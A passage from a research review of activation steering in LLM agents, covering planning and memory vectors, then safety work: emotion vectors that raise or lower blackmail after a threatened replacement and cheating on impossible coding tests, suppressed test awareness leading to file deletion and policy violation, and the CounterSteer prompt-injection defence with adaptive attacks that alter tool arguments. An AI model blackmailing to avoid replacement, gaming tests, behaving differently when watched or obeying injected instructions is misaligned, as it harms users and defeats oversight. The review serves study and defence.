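| Declaring the task complete too early | 8.0% | 40.0% | Weaker with the step-level vector |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that whole-run vectors encourage early planning, while step-level vectors correct local errors. Their evidence here is one selected case, and the feature activity is hard to interpret. The steered agent finds the food sooner, so it spends more of its run placing things, and the placement feature's activity may therefore be a result of the better run rather than its cause.

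The percentages in the table have a similar problem because they depend on run length. A feature active for just the first five steps of every run would cover 36% of a 14-step run but 10% of a 50-step run, so it would look like a mark of success simply because successful runs are shorter. DeepSeek-V3.2 also had these success statistics as input when it wrote the labels, so a label such as "premature" is not independent evidence that the feature is harmful.

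### Fewer loops or better plans?

A second case shows what steering may improve. Agents had to put two CDs in a safe, but could carry only one object at a time. The agent with a written workflow took one CD and tried to take another, which the game didn't allow. The agent then acted as if it held the second CD and kept trying to put it in the safe until the run failed.

The steered agent made the same mistake and planned to carry both CDs to the safe. At the safe, it put down the one CD it actually held and went back for the other. It recovered better than the other agent, but its original plan was just as impossible. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe its behaviour as correct multi-step planning.

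Recovering from errors and avoiding loops are valuable, especially under a turn limit, but they are different abilities from planning a good order of actions. Step-level pairs contrast repeated and rejected commands with the rest, so steering based on them should most directly reduce those commands. A program could provide some of that benefit without changing the activations, by blocking an immediate repeat and asking the agent for another command.

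Whole-run pairs could capture planning as well, but failed runs also contain far more aimless activity. The feature for redundant observation was active in 46.2% of steps in failed runs and 7.3% in successful ones. Counting repeated and invalid commands separately from valid ones would help distinguish better planning from a drop in aimless activity. For example, if 15 of the 19 steps that disappeared from the heating run were repeats or invalid moves, better planning could explain at most the other four.

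### Reading success partway through a run

Methods that steer towards success assume that the model's activations differ between runs that will succeed and runs that won't. Zhao and colleagues used a linear classifier on the last token to tell successful ALFWorld runs from failed ones with 99.55% accuracy. But the outcome is already settled by the last token, so the classifier may be detecting a very long transcript or a final message from the game.

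In April 2026, Kaur and colleagues looked for signs of success at each step. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on expert runs. Each step's value $r$ is the average final score of sampled continuations, as described earlier. A value of 0.9 is clearly good and 0.1 clearly bad, but a label needs a cut-off somewhere in between. They chose it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with a calibration set of known ones. With $n_s$ successful and $n_f$ failing steps in the calibration set, a new step gets two p-values:

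$$p_s = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{successful steps with value} \le r\}}{1 + n_s}, \qquad p_f = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{failing steps with value} \ge r\}}{1 + n_f}.$$

The step counts as successful if $p_s \ge 0.1$ and $p_f < 0.1$, and as failing if the reverse holds. Suppose there are 19 calibration steps of each kind and a new step has a value of 0.8. If eight of the successful calibration steps score 0.8 or lower and none of the failing ones score 0.8 or higher, then $p_s = 9/20 = 0.45$ and $p_f = 1/20 = 0.05$, so the new step counts as successful. A step with $p_s = 0.20$ and $p_f = 0.25$ fits both groups, so it gets no label.

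The method guarantees that at most 10% of successful steps are labelled as failing, and at most 10% of failing steps as successful, provided that new steps come from the same distribution as the calibration steps. This guarantee doesn't limit the errors of anything built on the labels, including a steering vector.

Kaur and colleagues then trained a linear probe for each layer and step. In ScienceWorld, probes in the four reported layers were 83% to 100% accurate on familiar kinds of task and 50% to 100% on unfamiliar ones. In ALFWorld, they were 60% to 95% accurate. Every ALFWorld figure is a multiple of five, which would fit a test set of only 20 examples per probe, so differences between layers and steps may be largely due to chance.

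The probes did very well even at step 2, when the agent has hardly done anything, and all of the ScienceWorld probes were perfect at that step. They may be detecting from the instructions whether the task is easy. A direction that represents "this is an easy task" would predict success very well, but adding it to the activations wouldn't make a hard task easier.

### Is a gain of 1.1% "competitive"?

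To test steering, the researchers computed a direction from successful and failing activations and added it once per run, at step 3, where the two kinds of trajectory begin to diverge. The coefficient was small, at 0.025. They tested this only in ScienceWorld, against three other ways of improving the same agent:

| Method | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| One push at step 3 | 1.1% |
| Best-of-N sampling (generate several candidates and keep the best) | 2.8% |
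| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (train on the agent's own good runs) | 4.2% |
| Direct preference optimisation (train on pairs of better and worse runs) | 6.8% |

The gain from steering is well under half the gain from best-of-N sampling and about a sixth of the gain from preference training. Kaur and colleagues call it "competitive" with these more resource-intensive methods, which is not true of its size. They also call the result preliminary, which is a better description. Steering could be competitive per unit of compute, because adding a vector takes almost none, but a fair comparison would include the substantial resources needed to produce the labels behind the vector.

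Their two examples don't settle whether the improvement comes from better planning or fewer loops. In one, the agent had to measure a substance's temperature. Without steering, it did things in the wrong order, hallucinated that it was holding the thermometer and got stuck in a loop. The steered agent followed the order in the instructions and finished. It seems to have both planned better and avoided the loop, and overall accuracy doesn't separate these two effects.

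### Borrowing experience from a stronger agent

A weak agent produces few successful runs from which to build a steering vector, so *REVEAL* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used runs from a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, which attempted each task four times. The researchers fed the text of these runs through smaller open models and recorded the smaller models' activations, so they didn't need access to GPT-5.6-sol's internals.

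They compared short events, each consisting of feedback from a tool and the agent's response. For every task with both outcomes, they paired events from successful runs with events from failed ones. In a pair, the feedback had to change the activations by a similar amount. They then kept the half of the pairs that differed most in how long that change lasted. Each event contributes

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(h_{\text{start}} + h_{\text{end}}\right) - h_{\text{before}},$$

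where the three activations come from the start of the response, its end and the token just before it. The steering vector is the average of $r$ for successful runs minus $r$ for failed runs. The agent receives it once before every response, with the same strength throughout.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks in which an agent works on a computer through typed commands. The numbers of tasks completed were:

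| Model | Unsteered | Prompt about using feedback | Simple contrast vector | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30 | 31 | 32 | 35 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 18 | 13 | 22 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The result extends the case for steering to much larger models and more realistic tasks than those in the memory study. Steering helped each model complete five or six more tasks. The elaborate selection of events accounted for one to three of those, compared with a simple contrast between successful and failed runs. Qwen3.6-27B completed 32 tasks when fine-tuned on the same trajectories, fewer than with steering.

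Du and colleagues built the vectors from runs on the benchmark's own tasks and set none of those tasks aside for testing. The vectors may therefore work better on these tasks than on new ones, even though a single direction can't store many solutions.

Qwen3.6-27B's average run also got shorter, falling from 23.3 rounds to 13.9 and from 48 tool calls to 28. Since the agent completed more tasks, giving up early is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The drop is consistent with either better plans or fewer pointless retries.

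In one case, steering does seem to have changed the agent's strategy. The agent had to count the tokens in a dataset, and the count depended on how it joined the text fields. The unsteered agent noticed this ambiguity but submitted 79,566 without testing the alternatives. The steered agent compared several ways of counting and changed its answer to 79,586. GPT-5.6-sol had also tested the alternatives.

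### What a stored vector can hold

Zhao and colleagues assumed that facts belong in text. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) tested this assumption in chat with two Qwen3.5 models. Jumle recorded how a statement such as "My dog's name is Pepper" changed the activations, stored the average change and added it to the activations in a later conversation on a related subject.

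When a fact is in the context, attention can retrieve the part relevant to each new question. A stored vector is the same for every question, so it should retain only content that is useful for all of them. The results fit this explanation. The models used the fact properly in 96% to 98% of replies when it was in the prompt, but in no more than 15% when it was supplied as a stored vector. Increasing the steering strength made them repeat the word "Pepper".

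General leanings, such as being vegetarian, carried over somewhat better, but only in a narrow range of steering strengths. At $\alpha = 1$, steering shifted replies by 0.20 and 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, while stating the leaning in the prompt shifted them by 0.72 and 0.81. Jumle's preregistered test of leanings failed, though other LLM judges rated the effect more favourably.

The choice of what to subtract also matters. To store "I can't stand jazz", Jumle took the activations for that statement and subtracted those for either the opposite statement or a set of similar dislikes, such as rock and pop. Subtracting the opposite statement steered recommendations away from jazz, but subtracting the similar dislikes steered them towards it, because that removed the dislike and left the concept of jazz.

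This suggests that a vector could encode a tendency for an agent, such as "check closed containers", but not the fact that the mug is in cabinet 3. It may also explain why steering and workflows work well together, since the workflow text can supply the particular steps. If so, contrasting successful and failed runs on the same task seems sensible, because subtraction removes what the runs have in common and leaves the difference in behaviour.

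### Steering whether an agent uses its memory

A vector can also help without holding any content. *TASK Memory* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, November 2026) kept facts as written notes and used steering to control whether the model relied on them. Models may rely on such notes too little, ignoring a correct note because they learned an older fact in training, or too much, applying it to the wrong person or thing.

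Each note therefore has two trained vectors. The "adopt" vector $v^+$ makes the model answer from the note, and the "restrain" vector $v^-$ makes it answer as if the note weren't there:

$$h' = h + g\,v^+ + (1 - g)\,v^-.$$

The gate $g$ is 1 if the model's activations indicate that the question concerns the note's subject, and 0 otherwise. In Qwen3-8B, on questions from a dataset of altered facts, steering with this gate raised correct use of notes from 88.2% to 96.7% and reduced misuse on related questions from 39.2% to 7.5%. Without the note, the vectors produced the right answer 1.7% of the time, the same as the unmodified model. An average of all the notes' vectors worked almost as well as each note's own, so most of the effect comes from a general tendency to use or ignore notes.

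Nearly all of these tests are single questions. The one agent test used 57 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, with at most 12 steps per run. The agent completed almost none of them with or without steering. It passed 25.9% of the checks with text notes alone and 28.1% with both text notes and steering, a difference that could be due to chance.

The method may also need changes before it works for agents, because using both vectors lowered accuracy from 69.0% to 62.2% on questions that require several facts in a row. Such a question doesn't name every subject involved, so the restrain vector suppressed notes that the model needed. An agent halfway through a task is often in the same position, because its latest observation may not mention the note it needs next.

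### Changing the push during a run

Neural Procedural Memory acknowledges that a vector that stays the same for a whole run can't favour searching at the start and placing objects later. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), a study of models that control robots, the activations in successful steered runs stayed close to the average for unsteered successes. In failed steered runs, they moved only part of the way there or drifted back towards the average for failures. This could mean that the effect of steering wore off. But activations also reflect what the robot is doing, so if it had dropped an object, its activations would probably resemble those of a failed run even if the steering was still working.

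In *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) let a program choose a new steering policy at every turn of coding tasks that took between 10 and more than 200 turns. The most useful policy can change during a task because more investigation helps when a bug is unfamiliar, for example, but delays the repair once the agent has enough evidence.

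The program receives a reward only at the end of the task. During the run, it relies on hints, which are predictions of each policy's usefulness that may come from the model's activations. If it uses one policy for a whole task and the hints add up to 25 but the final reward is 20, the hints overrated that policy by 5, and the program corrects its estimate. If it switches policies during the task, the final reward doesn't show which policy's hints were wrong. The program therefore links its random choices within a task to make using a single policy throughout more likely.

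Luan and colleagues prove that the program's expected shortfall against the best single policy shrinks as the hints improve. The proof assumes that each policy's reward at each turn is fixed in advance, regardless of the program's earlier choices. This assumption doesn't hold for real agents, because an edit at turn 10 changes what is useful at turn 20. The method still outperformed fixed steering policies and a simpler adaptive method in the paper's experiments on two coding benchmarks.

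Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured how much the timing of a correction matters, using text messages instead of vectors. They replayed 1,864 agent runs, inserted a correction after each step except the last and let the agent continue, which produced about 82,000 new endings. In AppWorld runs that would have succeeded without a correction, adding one at a random step lowered the average score by up to 0.14 with one model and 0.32 with another.

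None of the 14 measures of the model's uncertainty reliably identified the best step for a correction. The most consistent had a typical rank correlation of only 0.15 with the correction's benefit, where 1 would be a perfect match. A monitor trained on the measured outcomes did better, raising scores by 7.8 points on average. It combined all the measures and limited how often it disrupted successful runs. Vectors may disrupt runs more or less than messages do, but steering at the same step of every run, as at step 3 in ScienceWorld, also risks disrupting successful ones.

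## Can steering make an agent's conduct safer or less safe?

The steering experiments described so far were meant to make agents more active or more successful. Steering can also make an agent more or less likely to blackmail someone, cheat on a task or obey an attacker. The safer settings usually reduce the amount of useful work the agent does.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's closed models. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, including "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and had the model write short stories in which characters experience each emotion. It wrote about 1,000 stories per emotion, according to The Decoder's news report *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. The researchers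 then ran the stories back through the model, recorded its activations and took the pattern characteristic of each emotion as its vector.

Before steering, the researchers checked the vectors on a large collection of documents and found that each was most active on passages linked to its emotion. They also tested prompts that differed only in a number, such as the dose of Tylenol a user reported taking. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector became less active. Since only the number changed, the vectors can't be responding to emotional words alone. Anthropic doesn't treat this as evidence that the model feels anything, and whether "desperate" is the right name for a vector is a separate question from what the vector does.

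### Blackmail by an email assistant

In the first agent experiment, the model played an AI email assistant at a fictional company. The assistant learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the affair for blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does this.

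The "desperate" vector was active while the model read other people's desperate emails. It became active again when the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and chose blackmail. To find out whether the vector contributes to that choice, the researchers steered with it and with the "calm" vector. *Registering a Prediction Based on Anthropic's Emotions Paper*, a LessWrong post that quotes the full paper, gives the rates at a steering strength of 0.05:

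| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Both vectors work when added and when subtracted, unlike the early maze vectors. Steering away from "calm" also changed the tone of the text, which included the line "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

Other emotions had less straightforward effects. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. If only blackmail were counted, this would look like an improvement. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, so suppressing an unpleasant emotion does not always make the model safer.

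Steering towards calm may not always make an agent safer either. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the later model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" shortened the model's deliberation and made destructive actions more common. Steering towards frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. An operator who adds a calming vector to prevent blackmail might therefore get an agent that is more careless when nobody is threatening it.

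### A smaller test with more controls

*Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State* tried a similar experiment on Gemma 3 12B, an open model, and added two controls: random directions and a check on whether the output still made sense. The vector came from 20 pairs of sentences that described the same situation in a desperate or a calm way. The author added it at layer 16, with these results:

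| Steering | Blackmail | Coherent output |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, strength 2 | 0% | 73% |
| Calm, strength 1 | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate, strength 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, strength 2 | 0% | 7% |
| Four random directions, strength 2 | 0% | 0% |

The percentages fit 15 runs per setting, which would mean 10 cases of blackmail without steering, 2 with mild steering toward calm and 12 with mild steering toward desperation. The drop from 10 to 2 is unlikely to be chance, but the rise from 10 to 12 could easily be. The study is therefore good evidence only that steering toward calm reduces blackmail.

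The comparison with random directions shows that Gemma tolerates strong steering towards calm better than equally strong steering in a random direction. It reveals little about blackmail, because Gemma wrote gibberish under the random steering and so couldn't make a coherent threat. The most useful result, at strength 1, has no random-direction control.

The author also tried a more obvious direction, the average difference between runs that ended in blackmail and runs that did not. By the end of the model's reasoning, a linear probe could predict the outcome with an AUC of 0.74. (AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random blackmail run above a random run without blackmail, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But subtracting the direction lowered blackmail from 67% to between 53% and 60%, a drop that could be chance. Ablating it in all 48 layers turned every output into gibberish,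 so no blackmail occurred.

This failure is puzzling because the blackmail direction and the desperate-calm direction are similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75. But the author steered them at different layers and on different scales, and these differences may explain the contrast even if emotion plays no special role.

### Cheating in a composed tone

Anthropic's second agent experiment used coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, the model had to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then used a shortcut that relied on a mathematical property shared by all the test inputs, which passed the tests but would fail on other lists.

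Activation of the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating across a set of similar tasks, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

When the researchers increased cheating by steering the model away from "calm", its output included outbursts in capitals and the question "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but in some cases the reasoning read as composed and methodical. Anyone watching the transcript for signs of distress would have missed these cases, though a reviewer could still have found the shortcut in the code.

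Anthropic suggests monitoring such vectors as an early warning. The steering result gives this idea some support, because the vector can affect conduct without affecting tone. But steering may separate tone from conduct in a way that rarely happens naturally. Measuring how much a monitor would add would require counting how often unsteered models cheat in a composed tone while the vector is active.

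### Steering a coding model away from cheating

*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, tried to reduce cheating on 103 tasks from ImpossibleBench, the benchmark whose tests contradict the written specification. The author used contrastive activation addition to find a "cheating direction" in a coding model and subtracted it at several layers, either during prefill only or throughout the run:

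| Steering | Cheated | Solved legitimately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 23.3% |
| Prefill only | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Whole run | 1.0% | 13.5% |

These rates correspond to about 8, 4 and 1 cases of cheating and about 24, 13 and 14 legitimate solutions. Steering during prefill roughly halved both, which would also happen if it simply made the model worse at programming. Steering throughout the run was more selective, since it removed almost all the cheating but only about two-fifths of the legitimate solutions. It still eliminated about ten legitimate solutions while preventing seven cases of cheating. That may be acceptable where a wrong program that passes its tests would do serious damage, but it is a large loss for ordinary coding work.

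On the tasks where the model was most prone to cheat, steering only during prefill eliminated cheating, and the model solved 31.3% of tasks legitimately. With steering during both prefill and decoding, it cheated on 6.3% and solved 50% legitimately. These percentages fit a subset of only 16 tasks, so the difference in cheating is probably a single task. According to the thesis, the model may commit to cheating mainly during prefill. Results on the full set of tasks give little support for this, because continuing to steer during decoding reduced cheating further, from about four cases to one.

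Steering towards refusal involves a similar trade-off. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that stronger steering reduced harmful tool calls towards zero, but the agents also used tools less for harmless requests. Conversely, interventions that weaken refusal in chat can also weaken it in agents.

### When the model is less likely to treat a scenario as a test

Developers test an agent's conduct in invented scenarios, and the agent may behave better if it detects that they are invented. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, describes an attempt to measure this effect. The main test used 100 scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to do something wrong, such as destroying evidence. The model took no misaligned action, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

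The researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between pairs of prompts, such as one stating that the AI is being tested and one stating that it is talking to a user. The researchers steered away from each vector in turn, at every token, and excluded garbled transcripts.

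In all 14 cases, the model mentioned tests less often. Some vectors also led to misaligned actions. Most did so in 1% to 5% of scenarios or in none, and the highest rates were 8% to 9%. Steering with ten random SAE features of the same length produced no misaligned actions and had a smaller effect on mentions of tests. Disturbing the model's activations therefore does not by itself explain the misaligned actions.

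In one scenario, the agent had been passing company techniques to students, and a compliance scan was about to reveal it. A maintenance window allowed the agent to delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. The unsteered model refused to delete them and didn't mention being tested. The steered model completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files, without writing any reasoning about whether it should. The unsteered model may have refused partly because it recognised the test without saying so. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning.

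In longer tests, a second model controlled the situation over several turns. In one of these, the agent had to build a content filter and had access to user data labelled "Do Not Use". When the researchers inhibited the "fake or suspicious content" feature, the agent used the data while stating that this violated the policy. Poor reasoning is a less convincing explanation here, because the agent understood the rule it was breaking.

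The effect of steering depended heavily on the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unsteered model always mentioned the test and never misbehaved, and steering led to misconduct in one or a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, the unsteered model mentioned the test only 10% of the time, and steering produced no misconduct.

A score of zero in a safety report may depend partly on the model recognising the test. The 8% to 9% figure is the highest rate from 14 vectors in scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. Those vectors may also affect ethical conduct directly. The result could arise without strategic deception if recognising a test prompts the model to follow its principles.

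Anthropic argues that Claude Sonnet 4.5's good conduct is mostly genuine, because even with steering it misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did without steering (about 11% on the main test). In an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, however, steering with almost every vector eliminated mentions of tests, and misconduct sometimes rose above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model's conduct in ways unrelated to test awareness. Alternatively, the final model's test awareness may have been harder to suppress, in which case the steered rates still understate how much that awareness affects its conduct.

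Newer models raise the same problem. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding of "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour when it inhibited Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Mythos 5 describes significant rates of test awareness that the model does not always put into words. Counting remarks about testing in transcripts will therefore miss some of this awareness, which makes experiments on the activations more useful.

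### Making hidden instructions easier to ignore

An agent's conduct can also become unsafe because of what it reads. In an indirect prompt injection, which AgentDojo simulates, a tool result contains an attacker's instruction. For example, a user asks for a summary of some emails, and one email contains an instruction to send a message to the attacker.

Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, presents a defence that subtracts a "treat this as an instruction" direction from every token of every tool result. To find the direction, Russinovich ran each model on many texts with injected instructions, which varied in how much authority they claimed. The direction is the difference of means between instructions that the model followed and those it resisted. The software then applies this edit during prefill, at three layers in most of the models tested:

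$$h' = \|h\|\,\frac{h - \alpha\sigma\,\hat{d}}{\|h - \alpha\sigma\,\hat{d}\|}.$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is the direction, scaled to length one, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along it. The fraction restores the activation's original length. For example, if $h = (3, 4)$, $\hat{d} = (0, 1)$ and $\alpha\sigma = 4$, subtraction gives $(3, 0)$. This has length 3, so rescaling it to the original length of 5 gives $(5, 0)$.

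The software only needs the start and end positions of each tool result, and doesn't have to detect attacks. It never edits the user's request or the tokens the model generates, although the steering still affects the generated tokens through the key-value cache.

### The acceptance tests

Russinovich first ranked candidate directions by whether separate parts of the data gave similar results and whether each direction still worked on a level of claimed authority not used in fitting. These checks were not strict, since the direction for GLM-4.5-Air advanced to the next stage with a similarity score of only 0.31 to 0.33, against a reference value of 0.70.

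To pass the causal test, subtracting the direction had to make the model follow fewer injected instructions on new examples, and adding it had to make the model follow more. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding it raised the attack success rate from 13.5% to 55.8%. Matched random directions never raised attack success. Gemma-4-31B already followed every injected instruction without steering, so the test could measure only the effect of subtraction.

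The defended model also had to keep acting, so that it couldn't pass by doing nothing. If the model sometimes took no action even without an attack, the defence had to avoid making inaction more common.

Some promising candidate directions failed the causal test. A "prohibition" direction cleanly separated new attacks that succeeded from those that failed, but steering with it left attack success at about 30%. The blackmail direction in Gemma also predicted the outcome without controlling it.

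### Results on AgentDojo

Russinovich tested five open models on 180 of the 629 attack cases in AgentDojo. A case counts as compromised if the agent achieves the attacker's goal. The last column compares the defended agent's success on ordinary tasks with that of the undefended agent:

| Model | Compromised without defence | Compromised with defence | Ordinary task success, compared with undefended |
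|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The reduction is large in every model except Llama, which was rarely compromised to begin with. Llama also completed only about a quarter of the ordinary tasks without the defence, so its score of 100% is little evidence of how much the defence would reduce a capable agent's performance on such tasks.

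In gpt-oss-20b, every remaining compromise came from a task where the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document. Obeying the document is arguably correct there, and Russinovich doesn't try to prevent it. On the other tasks, the agent was compromised in 0 of 141 cases with the defence, compared with 39% without it.

Attacks succeed more often than this when the attacker adapts to the defended agent. AutoDojo, a program that rewrites each injection up to six times in response to the agent's behaviour, succeeded in 17.5% of cases on gpt-oss-20b and 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, compared with 67.3% and 73.0% without the defence.

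Knowing the steering vector helped attackers less. In a separate test on gpt-oss-20b, an attack that optimised its text using the exact vector and steering strength succeeded in 2 of 52 cases, so the defence evidently doesn't depend on keeping the vector secret.

### The cost in useful work

The table's 94.4% for gpt-oss-20b does not count differences in typography, such as unusual spaces and dashes, as mismatches. With AgentDojo's original text matching, the figure is 85.2%, which is more relevant if another program needs the exact characters.

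Steering reduces performance more when the agent has to reason about the steered text itself. When test questions were inside a steered passage, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on a set of maths problems did not change, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 percentage points and its success at following detailed instructions fell by 15.2. Steering may therefore affect an agent that works through a long retrieved report more than one that copies a date from an email.

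Much of the drop in ordinary task success under this defence seems to come from disturbing the activations at all, since two random directions of the same size lowered success even more than the chosen one. A better direction might not make the drop much smaller. A weaker push would, but it would also let more attacks through.

Other defences also have drawbacks. In a separate comparison on gpt-oss-20b, the steered agent was compromised in 9.1% of cases and kept 90.6% of its ordinary task success. PIGuard, a filter that tries to detect injections, cut compromises to 1.1% but left the agent with only 58.2% of its ordinary success. PromptGuard-2, a filter that is more cautious about flagging text, left ordinary work intact but allowed 20.5% of attacks. In another comparison, SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model, allowed 9 of 180 attacks and steering allowed 12, a difference that could be due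 to chance. Steering is a reasonable trade-off for someone who can access a model's activations but doesn't want to retrain it.

### Why altered arguments still get through

Some attacks change the details of a legitimate tool call rather than making the agent call a different tool. Russinovich calls this "parameter manipulation". For example, if a user asks an agent to pay a bill and an attacker has added a false item to it, the agent makes the payment the user asked for, but for the wrong amount.

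CounterSteer reduced these attacks sharply when the wording was fixed in advance. In GLM-4.5-Air, for example, their success fell from 80.8% to 1.9% on one set of web pages. The weakness appeared when an attacker could keep trying. Russinovich tested 24 wordings against each of 18 examples on gpt-oss-20b, and counted an example as broken if any wording worked:

| Attack on the defended agent | Examples broken | Success per attempt |
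|---|---|---|
| Make it call the attacker's tool | 3 of 18 | 0.7% |
| Alter the arguments of a legitimate call | 13 of 18 | 30.3% |

Without the defence, attempts to alter arguments worked 70.8% of the time and broke all 18 examples. Steering therefore more than halves the success rate of individual attempts, but this doesn't help much against an attacker who can make 24 attempts. The most effective wordings were plain corrections to a value, with no claim of authority. The steering direction came from injections that varied in claimed authority, so subtracting it may have little effect on a plain correction.

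The timing of the decision also seems to matter. Linear probes predicted whether the attack would succeed at about chance level on the injected text and at later points in the prompt (AUC 0.45 to 0.53), but did much better where the model wrote the altered argument (AUC 0.82 to 0.90). In the transcripts, the model first quotes the injected sentence in its reasoning and then adopts the value. By that point the instruction is part of the model's generated text, which CounterSteer does not steer.

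Adding steering during decoding did not solve the problem. In a test with 65 examples, attacks succeeded 4 times with it and 5 times without it. With steering at both stages, the search over wordings still broke 11 of the 18 examples. It broke only 1 of the 18 with SecAlign, although SecAlign's training had included similar wordings. For steered agents, Russinovich recommends separately checking where each argument came from. A payment program could then reject an account number that appears only in a retrieved web page, regardless of how the model came to use it.

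CounterSteer also leaves tool descriptions unedited, and attackers can hide instructions there too. *Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents* tested fixed vectors against such attacks in Qwen3-8B. Some vectors substantially changed the model's resistance. A difference-of-means vector often made the attack less salient, and a vector built from SAE features often broke repetitive loops in the model's reasoning, so the change did not come simply from more refusals.

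### Does the agent mistake a web page for its user?

One explanation of prompt injection is that the model represents text from a tool as if the user had written it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper that Russinovich builds on, used linear probes to measure how closely the activations on a text resembled those on a user's message. Attacks were more likely to succeed when the resemblance was stronger. If this resemblance makes the model obey injected instructions, moving the activations on tool text from "user" towards "tool" should protect the agent.

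Russinovich tested that prediction on two models and got different results. In gpt-oss-20b, steering along the user-tool direction alone changed how often attacks succeeded. Successful injections also looked more like user text than failed ones did at all 12 layers examined, although most injected text still looked more like tool output than the legitimate text beside it. The deployed vector for this model therefore includes a small share of the user-tool direction.

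In Qwen3-30B, resemblance to a user's message did not predict which attacks would succeed. Steering along the user-tool direction at a comparable strength made no difference, but steering along the direction built from followed and resisted instructions worked. Role confusion may therefore be part of the cause in gpt-oss-20b, but it can't be the general explanation. A defence that only makes tool results look less like user messages could fail completely on another model.

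## Why can steering that works in chat act differently inside an agent?

A steering direction that controls one model may do nothing in another, as with the user-tool direction in Qwen3-30B. Its effect can also change when the same model moves from chat to an agent loop. A chat reply usually ends soon after the model is steered, while an agent reads what it has written, receives tool results that depend on its actions, and follows a prompt that specifies a fixed format. All of these can strengthen or weaken an effect measured in chat.

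### Four routes from one push to later actions

In the example near the start, a researcher steered at layer 13 while an agent wrote one command, then switched the steering off. Such a push can spread by four routes:

1. Later layers: the layers above 13 turn the shift into different probabilities for the next token.
2. The key-value cache: later tokens draw on stored keys and values that still carry the shift.
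3. The text: the altered command stays in the transcript, and the agent reads it again at every step.
4. The environment: if the command deletes a file, the file is gone at every later step.

A single chat reply involves only the first three. Steering once at step 3, as in the ScienceWorld experiment described earlier, can affect step 10 only through the cache, the text or the environment.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of trained steering vectors in reasoning models, found that the change a vector makes to the model's activations spreads out as it passes through the layers and becomes nearly orthogonal to the steering vectors that work in later layers. A probe that looks for the original direction in those layers could therefore miss much of the effect.

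*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traced which parts of the later layers matter when a vector steers refusal. Removing the vector's influence on attention values, or its direct influence on the MLP steps, changed the success rate of harmful requests by at least 45%. Freezing the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, made little difference. The vector thus mostly changed what the model took from earlier tokens rather than which tokens it drew on.

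### Separating the cache from the text

A researcher can separate the second route from the third by re-encoding the transcript, which means discarding the cache and processing the same text again without steering. Suppose an agent has finished a steered turn, steering is now off, and the researcher measures how often it asks the user a question on the next turn. The numbers here are invented:

| What the agent continues from | Asks a question |
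|---|---|
| Steered transcript, original cache | 20% |
| Steered transcript, re-encoded without steering | 45% |
| Unsteered transcript | 60% |

The first two rows have identical text, so the 25-point difference between them must come from the cache. The 15-point difference between the last two rows comes from the text and from anything the steered agent changed in its environment. Giving the agent fixed tool responses removes the environment from the comparison.

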